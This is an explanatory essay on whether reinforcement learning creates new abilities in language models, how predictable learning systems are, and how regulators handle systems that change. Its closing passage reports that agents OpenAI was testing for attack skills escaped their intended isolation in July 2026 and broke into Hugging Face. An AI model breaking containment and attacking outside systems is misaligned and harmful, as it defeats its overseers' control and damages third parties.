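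Researchers can test whether a system has a solution by checking whether it can use that solution without repeating the search that found it. TD-Gammon's trained network passes because it can judge a new position at once. AlphaGo passes only in part because it still needed to search during the game to choose move 37. The language model behind AlphaEvolve fails unless someone puts the finished program back into its prompt. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive passes because it keeps its new tools for the next task.

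## Reinforcement learning in language models

AlphaZero started from random play, so its skill at chess had to come from training. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions to mathematical problems. If its scores then rise, it may have gained new methods, or it may only be using old ones more reliably. Researchers disagree about which happens, and both sides have supporting experiments.

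Most of these experiments use verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check the answers. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then changes the model's weights so that attempts like the right ones become more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. The updated model makes the next group of attempts. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the program needs only the correct final answer or, for code, a set of tests.

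If every attempt in a group fails, there is no success to strengthen. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that training needs some outside structure to get past them.

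### The formula for training near the base model

With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero if training changes nothing.

At the best compromise between reward and divergence, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. A little extra probability must therefore be worth the same wherever it goes. Its worth is the response's reward minus a cost, which grows as the response becomes more likely than it was in the base model:

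reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) = the same value for every response

Solving this for the new probability gives the reweighting formula from Li and Liu that appeared earlier:

new probability = constant × old probability × e^(reward/β)

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

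| Chance of success before | After, with β = 0.1 | After, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, nobody could get the one-in-a-billion behaviour from the base model. If training made it happen a third of the time, it would count as new by the reach test, even though the formula only changes the probabilities of behaviours that were already possible.

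Real training is unlikely to achieve this, because the formula describes an ideal process that uses the reward for every possible response. Real training uses rewards only for the responses that the model produces, and a one-in-a-billion success will almost never be among them. Sampling is therefore often a tighter limit than the penalty, which researchers can weaken or leave out.

The formula also treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can raise or lower its chance of solving another.

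### When base models overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence for refinement comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematical tests used models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

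To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's results on these problems.

If training had only made existing successes more reliable, the two models should have scored the same after enough attempts. The base model's lead means training also made some solvable problems harder to solve. The formula doesn't predict this, because in it training never lowers the chance of success on any problem.

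*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) suggests that training can raise a model's success rate in one attempt but lower it over several because the model uses the same strategies across many problems. Suppose one method solves nine problems in ten, another solves only the tenth, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. A base model that picks each method half the time solves 50 percent of problems in one attempt and 99.9 percent in ten. Training favours the first method because it earns more reward. If the trained model uses that method 99 percent of the time, it solves 89 percent of problems in one attempt but only 91 percent in ten.

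This loss seems partly avoidable. In a test with 3,000 problems, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that after ordinary training, the model could no longer solve some problems that the base model had solved only rarely. A modified procedure kept the model close to the base model on those problems and preserved the rare solutions.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, and found that it did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The new solution methods came from the stronger model. The researchers limited their conclusion about reinforcement learning to current reinforcement learning methods, and suggested that longer training and more interaction with an environment might extend the range too.

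### Changes inside a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5 percent. By the reach test, training had added nothing new on these problems, although such easy problems were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

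The team also marked a related model's answers in two ways. Strict marking required both the right answer and the format that earned reward, while lenient marking ignored the format. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5 to 17.5 percent, but the lenient score only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. In one case, the base model got the right answer, 7, but left out the required tags. The trained model did almost the same arithmetic and added them.

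To see what had changed inside the network, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used the same 12,288 features for every stage of training so that they could compare the stages directly. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. When the team strengthened such features in the base model, its strict score rose to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained model's.

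These results are evidence against a new mechanism but don't rule one out. The features explained only about half of the variation in the network's activity, so the team could have missed a new computation. They also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. These stayed active while the trained model worked through a solution but faded in the base model. Forcing them to be active in the base model recovered only a small part of the improvement, so training had probably changed how the network kept a calculation going.

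Another comparison is with worked examples in a prompt, which can help a model without changing its weights. On school-level problems, adding a few examples raised the base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, nearly as much as reinforcement learning without examples, which raised it to 76 percent. On harder problems, examples raised the score from 36 to 45.2 percent, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4 percent. A better prompt might have raised the score further.

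### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 mathematics problems. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics.

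Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards go mostly to the responses a model already gives most often. If those responses are usually right, strengthening them can improve the model's score. In another model, OLMo 3, random rewards lowered the score on school-level problems from 86 to about 32 percent. Trained this way on a broad mixture of 10,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

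These experiments show that a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Accurate rewards may still be more informative than inaccurate ones.

### A barrier in the worst case

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied the limits of reward mathematically in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. In their model, a response consists of N pieces, each with k options, and only one response is correct. If the base model gives that response a probability of α, the number of checks training needs grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow as kᴺ.

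For a response with 20 pieces and 10 options for each, kᴺ is 10²⁰. Checking each piece as the model writes it makes the task far easier, as in the five-step chain described earlier, because the number of checks then grows roughly as N × k, which is 200 in this example.

The barrier also applies to a model's average error across all problems, including ones it did not practise. In the worst case, any training algorithm needs exponentially many checks to reduce this error much below the base model's level if the reward depends only on the finished answer.

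However, the proof covers a simplified language model in which the features are fixed and training changes only the final layer. Such a model resembles Watson's ranking software more than a network with trainable hidden units. Learning new features is one of the main ways such a network might go beyond its starting point. The proof also shows only that some sets of problems are this hard. Real problems may have patterns that let a model apply what it learns from easy ones to hard ones.

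This remedy also has a drawback, because a checker that marks every piece must be able to detect a correct beginning, and so provides much more information about the solution than one that marks only the final answer. If the model then learns to write the whole solution, the behaviour may be new to the model, but much of the information came from the checker.

### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues tested partial credit with two tasks. In the first, a model had to produce an exact line from a film. Before reinforcement learning, a model with 1.7 billion weights did so in 0.48 percent of attempts. Rewarding only the exact line raised its success rate to 10 percent, a result the team still regarded as a failure. They then graded the reward by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the target. The success rate rose to nearly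 50 percent.

The second task was a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Here, the partial credit was for steps in the reasoning. Another language model graded these by checking for five key parts of a correct solution.

| Training on the competition problem | Correct answers in 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| none | 3.9% |
| reward for the final answer only | 10.2% |
| reward for intermediate steps too | 92.2% |

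Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviours that the base model has a negligible chance of producing. Their results clearly show that partial credit can help where reward for the finished answer does little. But the base model's success rates before training weaken the claim about new behaviour. They were 0.48 percent, or about one success in 200 attempts, and 3.9 percent, or five in 128, so repeated sampling could have produced both behaviours without further training.

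The team also prepared versions of the models that never produced the target in testing. On the competition problem, such a version still gave no correct answers after training with partial credit. It did earn more reward for intermediate steps, so it had relearned parts of the solution.

Some of the model's successful solutions to the competition problem combined steps differently from the reference solution, which suggests that the model had learned more than a fixed text. But the team trained it on that one problem, so the high score is not evidence that it could solve others.

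### Combining known skills

Studies of skill combinations give better evidence of new behaviour, because researchers can control what the model knows at the start. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned separate operations, such as f and g, but never saw them combined as f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the operations through reinforcement learning, and could do so in new settings.

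Qu's experiment used the digit-moving and addition tasks described earlier. Each model first learned one or both operations, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems. Qu then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of 150 unpractised mixed problems that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after this training.

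| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| moving, plus 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| moving, plus 300 mixed examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| both, plus 100 mixed examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| both, plus 300 mixed examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

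Unlike the models that Yue and colleagues studied, these models never solved fewer problems after training than before. One likely reason is that the same general skill solves all of Qu's problems, so using it more often does not displace another method that some problems need.

Gemma's result with both operations is the strongest example of new behaviour here. Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Afterwards it solved 48 percent of the problems in a single attempt. Qu found in the training records that the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Reward could strengthen these few successes, and the improvement carried over to problems that the model had never solved.

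Whether training elicited a behaviour or created one depends on which problems are considered. Training made a rare behaviour more common on the training problems, but it produced a previously unseen one on the test problems. The second result matters more because people want a skill that works on new problems, and with a limit of 64 attempts, it meets the conditions for a new combination. With many more attempts, the base model might have solved some of the test problems too.

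### Testing the two-part prediction

Qu's two measurements, of whole solutions and of separate skills, are meant to predict the effects of training. The table above contains 18 combinations of model and training history. In nine, the model sometimes found whole solutions before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. In the other nine, it found none, and only one improved. The whole-solution measurement alone therefore predicted 17 of the 18 results.

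The second measurement was a less accurate predictor. A prediction that training helps when, and only when, both operations work separately would be right in 13 cases. It fails for all three models that learned only to move a digit and then saw 300 mixed examples, because the separate test missed their ability to add. It also fails for the two Qwen models that knew both operations but did not improve.

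Among models that had found no whole solutions before training, separate skills only weakly predicted whether reward would lead to improvement. One of the three models with both skills improved, and none of the six without them did. After 100 mixed worked examples, however, the models that knew both operations began to find whole solutions, while those that knew only one did not. Separate skills may therefore be more useful for predicting what a model can learn from demonstrations than what it can learn from reward.

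These counts come from one artificial task in which a researcher can name every component skill. A mathematical proof may have several valid breakdowns into skills, so a model could appear to lack a skill only because the researcher chose the wrong breakdown.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the models succeeded before training. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base models could already solve within 128 or 1,024 attempts, so training could add little that was new. Qu deliberately withheld the combination, so there was plenty for training to add. Neither result shows how often ordinary training creates new behaviour, because each depends on the problems the researchers chose.

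The length of training matters too. Du and colleagues found that about 86 percent of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps and mostly concerned format. A study that stopped then would have shown little except better presentation. Their model seemed to stop improving after 600 steps because the training schedule kept reducing the size of the updates. When they continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, the lenient score rose from 30 to 40.8 percent.

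Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They did not report whether the base model could already solve the additional problems if given many attempts, so the training may only have refined existing abilities. They also cite the 2025 paper *ProRL*, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. These findings make it unsafe to treat the result of a short training run as a limit on the method.

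A model's earlier training can also change the outcome of reinforcement learning. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished their initial training on text. The models' results improved both when they had one attempt and when they had many. When the models trained on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning tended to make them concentrate on answers they already favoured.

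The sampling budget affects both whether an ability is detected and whether it is called new or amplified. Gemma's ability to combine operations did not appear in 9,600 attempts on the test problems, but it did appear on the training problems. Someone who had sampled only the test problems would have expected training to fail, while someone who had sampled only the training problems might have concluded that training merely amplified an existing ability.

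### From small models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. Companies' leading models are probably much larger, and companies may train them for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Experiments on small models are good evidence about how the training works, because researchers can sample the base model thousands of times, change its starting skills and inspect its features, but they are weaker evidence about how much new behaviour the same kind of training produces in a leading model.

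Using a larger base model could make reinforcement learning either more or less likely to produce new abilities. A larger model probably solves more problems occasionally before this training, so the training would do more to strengthen existing abilities and less to create new ones. But those occasional successes would also let training start on harder problems, and what the model learned from them might carry over to problems it had never solved.

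The same training can have very different effects even on models of similar size. Gemma-3-1B and the two Qwen models had learned the same operations and received the same training, yet Gemma solved about half of the new problems and the Qwen models solved none. Du and colleagues found similar changes in format features in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, but their tests of whether features caused the improvement were inconclusive for the two larger models.

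Longer tasks may widen the gap between small and leading models. A model that can run programs and respond to the results receives new information at every step. Most of the experiments here used school problems, which the model answers in one go without receiving new information.

### Open problems that AI systems solved in 2026

By 2026, language models had solved some open mathematical problems, so at least some of their results were new to everyone. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant, autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, for example on the unit distance problem posed by Paul Erdős.

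*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a more systematic test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every system got the same problems and budget and had to work on its own.

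Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Four solved none. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, it solved three more. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

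The model had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers and some mathematical software. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August, so it could not have copied one from its training data. Chance is not a good explanation for the first two results either, because the model solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved the other three less consistently.

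The scores are also weak evidence of mathematical ability in general. Epoch AI stresses that having to write proofs in Lean makes the problems harder. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. A model might therefore find a proof but fail the test because it can't write the proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October.

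Epoch AI compared finished models, so its results don't show what gave GPT-6 Astra its ability. The initial training on text may have supplied the mathematical ideas, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to keep working on a problem and correct its mistakes. The tools and the long search during each attempt may also have been essential, as they were for AlphaEvolve.

A base model would probably struggle to work for 15 hours and produce a proof that passes every check. If so, the finished system has a new behaviour by the reach test, but reinforcement learning may not be responsible for all of it. To find out how much it contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and problems, then repeat the test after each stage of training. At about $200 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at one problem would cost about $200,000, and only someone with access to the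 base model could run them.

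## What can be predicted about a system that learns

Epoch AI knew before its Erdős test that every successful answer would be a proof in Lean, but not how many problems the models would solve, which ones, or by what argument. People who rely on a learning system may want to predict the form of its outputs, its average performance, one particular output, or the abilities it will gain from more training, and some of these are much harder to predict than others.

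| What someone wants to predict | Example for Watson | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| form of the output | an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1 | read the code that produces the output |
| average performance | the share of new clues it will get right | test it on a sample of clues |
| a particular output | "Toronto" | usually, run the system |
| new abilities | whether retraining will let it handle a type of clue it always gets wrong | no reliable general method |

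### What an interface guarantees

Watson's confidence was always between 0 and 1 because the formula for logistic regression only produces values in that range. During a game, IBM's team let the system do only what a contestant may do, so no clue and no set of weights could have made it send an email. Such limits hold however much the system is trained, as long as training cannot change the code that enforces them.

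Predicting the form of a system's output is more useful when that form allows few possible outputs. A medical program that can answer only "refer" or "do not refer" can make only two kinds of mistake, and a hospital can prepare for both. A program that writes English can produce any sentence. After IBM's researchers added the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang, to Watson's text, Watson still returned answers with confidence scores, but it swore in reply to one of the researchers.

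A guarantee about the form of a program's outputs is weakest when the program can run commands on a computer. The outputs are still only text, but their effects depend on everything the computer can reach, and the designers may not have a complete list of those things.

### How far to trust an average

Suppose an engineer picks one setting of a system's parameters, then tries it on n questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often luck will make the measured error rate differ from the true one by more than ε:

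chance of a gap larger than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Training instead uses the questions to select a setting that does well on them, and that setting may only have been lucky. If a million settings each answered yes/no questions by tossing its own coin, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 right in a row, and there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one of them did.

The remedy is to add up the chances for every setting that training could have picked. If there are |H| of them, the chance that any has a gap larger than ε is at most |H| times the figure above. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound on the gap between training error and future error:

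gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all the settings at once, including the one that training picked. For a million settings, 25,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is √((13.8 + 3.7) / 50,000), or 1.9 percentage points. If such a system gets 30 percent of its training questions wrong, we can be 95 percent confident that its future error rate will be between 28.1 and 31.9 percent.

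Because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|, a thousand times as many settings would raise the bound only to 2.2 points. But halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

But a million settings is very few. A single ranking model with all of Watson's features has 551 numbers. Even if each number took only one byte of memory, there would be 2⁴⁴⁰⁸ settings, and 25,000 examples would give a bound of 25 points, which is almost useless. Other bounds are tighter because they use more information about the model.

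Engineers usually avoid the problem by keeping some questions out of training. The trained system is then a single setting chosen before the test, so |H| is 1. IBM set aside more than 2,000 questions, and 2,000 give a bound of 3.0 points, however many parameters the system has. If engineers reused the same questions to choose the best of 7,000 versions, the bound would rise to 5.6 points.

All these figures apply only if future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. In 2010, before IBM's team adapted Watson, its accuracy was roughly 16 points lower on TREC questions than on *Jeopardy!* questions. Testing it on more *Jeopardy!* questions could not have revealed that gap.

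An average also doesn't show which cases a program gets wrong. If 4 percent of a hospital's X-rays are of children, a program that misreads all the children's X-rays can still be 96 percent accurate.

### Particular outputs and Rice's theorem

Anyone with a complete copy of Watson could have found out how it would answer a clue by giving the copy that clue. There is seldom a quicker way to predict the output of a system that searches text and combines hundreds of scores. Running a copy in advance works well when the inputs are known, but it is less useful in a game against people, because the next input depends on what they do. If a language model picks its words at random, a trial run shows only one of the answers it might give.

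In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written.

The property of printing "Toronto" at some point illustrates the proof. Given any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P with its output hidden and then prints "Toronto". The new program prints "Toronto" only if P stops, so a perfect checker for this property would reveal whether P stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so such a checker cannot exist.

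The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so a great deal can still be proved. For example, the earlier proof that no weights let a simple perceptron compute "exactly one" covers infinitely many systems. It is also easy to prove that in one of Watson's logistic regressions, raising a feature with a positive weight never lowers the confidence if the other features stay the same. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can also be useful.

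Many trained networks do a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stop, so Turing's problem does not arise. Someone could in principle test such a network on every input, but even for grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

Researchers therefore try to prove how a system will behave across whole ranges of inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for networks of 300 hidden units each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved that the networks met several requirements, and found an input for which one network violated another requirement. Such proofs become much harder as networks grow.

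Rice's theorem applies equally to hand-written and trained programs, so it is not evidence that learning makes software unpredictable. Trained programs are harder to predict mainly because, as Turing pointed out, their teachers know little about what happens inside them.

### Whether new abilities can be forecast

In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

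Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and gets credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
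|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily at single symbols therefore seems to make no progress for a long time and then to learn quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. When answers received partial credit, GPT-3's progress at arithmetic looked smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by marking them more strictly.

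This explains many of the jumps, but people often care about the strict score, since a sum with eight correct digits out of ten is still wrong. A smoother score helps with forecasting only if someone thinks of it before the larger model exists. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument and the reach test lead to the same conclusion about novelty. A model that gets each symbol right 70 percent of the time will get all ten symbols right in about three of 100 attempts, so a larger model that routinely gets all ten right has refined an existing ability.

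In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports successfully predicting GPT-4's pass rate on part of the Codex problem set from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The trend in earlier models did not predict GPT-4's performance on another task, where models had got worse as they grew but GPT-4 did better.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that performance followed a simple predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the rest, it jumped, fell, or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

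Luck in training may be one reason a skill can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small model, changing only the random choices made in training. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not. The chance of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump.

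Forecasting is easier when the model already exists and the question is how often it will do something rare. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per question has a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but will appear about 1,000 times in a billion questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the researchers estimated how likely each test question was to produce an unwanted response, measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the trend. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

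Qu's experiment fits this pattern. Occasional successes before training reliably predicted improvement, and the one wrong prediction was for a model that had not succeeded on any of the test problems. This evidence suggests that it is easier to predict that a rare behaviour will become common than that an absent one will appear.

### When a system keeps learning after release

Developers can freeze a system by fixing its parameters before they release it. A frozen system that uses no random numbers repeats its mistakes whenever it gets the same inputs, so engineers can reproduce and study them. Test results also stay valid as long as the inputs stay similar to those used in the tests. Performance can still decline as the world changes. For instance, Watson's stored text could not contain anything about events after IBM's team collected it.

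A system that keeps learning can adapt, but every update creates an untested version. If a company updates its system every week and tests each version on 2,000 fresh questions, each test gives a bound of 3.0 points that may fail 5 percent of the time, so the company can't be confident that all 52 bounds will hold over a year. To be 95 percent confident that all 52 hold, it would have to widen each bound to 4.4 points.

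The new data may also depend on what the system did earlier. If a program warns doctors about patients at risk of infection, and the doctors treat those patients early, fewer of them will fall ill. If the program then learns from these results, it may count its successful warnings as false alarms. Outsiders can also interfere, as Watson's opponents did by choosing clues that made it harder for Watson to learn about a category.

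### Rules that define acceptable change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device normally requires another review, which is inconvenient for manufacturers that want to retrain their software often. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

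Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) traces the idea to an FDA paper of 2019 and lists the three parts of a plan:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays. Under its plan, the company might retrain the program every three months on images from new scanners, and release an update only if the updated program finds at least 93 percent of the fractures in 2,000 fresh images of broken wrists. By the bound for a single test, the company could then be 95 percent confident that the true figure was about 90 percent or higher. The assessment might cover whether an update could improve results for adults but worsen them for children. Teaching the program to look for tumours would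 be outside the plan.

The FDA first finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The current version includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change is covered. It also explains when a change still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). An international forum of medical device regulators has since issued its own guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

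The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition also covers systems that do not learn after deployment. The Act does not address whether a system can gain new abilities.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, must show that these meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Article 43(4) requires them to do so again after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some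 systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Both sets of rules rely on predictions that manufacturers can make. A manufacturer can promise that an update will keep the same form of output and reach a stated average, without knowing what the system will output for any particular X-ray. The approach works less well for an ability that nobody planned, because tests written for the planned changes might never reveal it.

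Language models make this harder because users can ask them almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. It proposes assessing a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, first with standard tests of knowledge and safety, then with evidence from real or realistic clinical work. The level of scrutiny would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

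A sample of a doctor's work is informative partly because people who pass the same examinations tend to fail in familiar ways. A language model may answer a hard question well and an easy one badly, so regulators would probably need a larger and more varied sample. A device built on a language model may also change when another company updates that model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither guidance nor policy. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

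### From displaying answers to acting on them

The FDA's interest in how independently a device acts reflects an older argument about whether software should act at all. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that a charity concerned with the dangers of highly intelligent machines had neglected a simple way to make them safer.

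Karnofsky divided a program's work into two steps. First it calculates which action would best achieve some goal, given its data. A "tool" then shows a person the result, while an "agent" carries out the action. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool. Watson acted as an agent on television, but it could instead "simply display its top candidate answers to a question" with their scores.

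Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which used Google Maps as its example. In the emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he pointed out that anyone could connect a powerful predictor to a very simple "master" program that would repeatedly query it for the action that would best advance a goal, and then carry out that action. Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would be rather trivial.

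Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He was not sure that a program that could only send data over a network could achieve as much as a well-funded person. He also thought people would have little reason to build the loop. Google Maps, for example, does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and he thought connecting them would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

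Watson's design supports Tallinn's technical point. For most of a game, a fixed confidence threshold for buzzing was enough to turn its ranking of answers into an action. That rule was trivial compared with producing the ranking.

Karnofsky was right that displaying answers gives people a chance to catch mistakes. A person who saw Toronto only just ahead of Chicago, under the heading "U.S. Cities", would probably have chosen Chicago. IBM's team also kept some control over the version that acted by overriding certain bets. But a display protects people only if they can judge what it shows and have time to do so. A car's stability control would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's approval before braking a wheel.

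Karnofsky was less successful at predicting what people would build. Tallinn had predicted that competing developers would be under pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would also be more capable and worth more money than tools. In the online discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a participant wrote that people were turning text-generating models into agents as fast as possible. The same participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing those models, which at first did little except answer questions.

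A system is harder to predict when it runs in a loop, even if its parameters stay frozen. A program that gets 1 in 100 separate answers wrong has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, and an early error can spoil the later steps. Each action also changes the program's next input, so its actions can lead to situations unlike any in its tests, which the error bound does not cover.

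### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack practice targets, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

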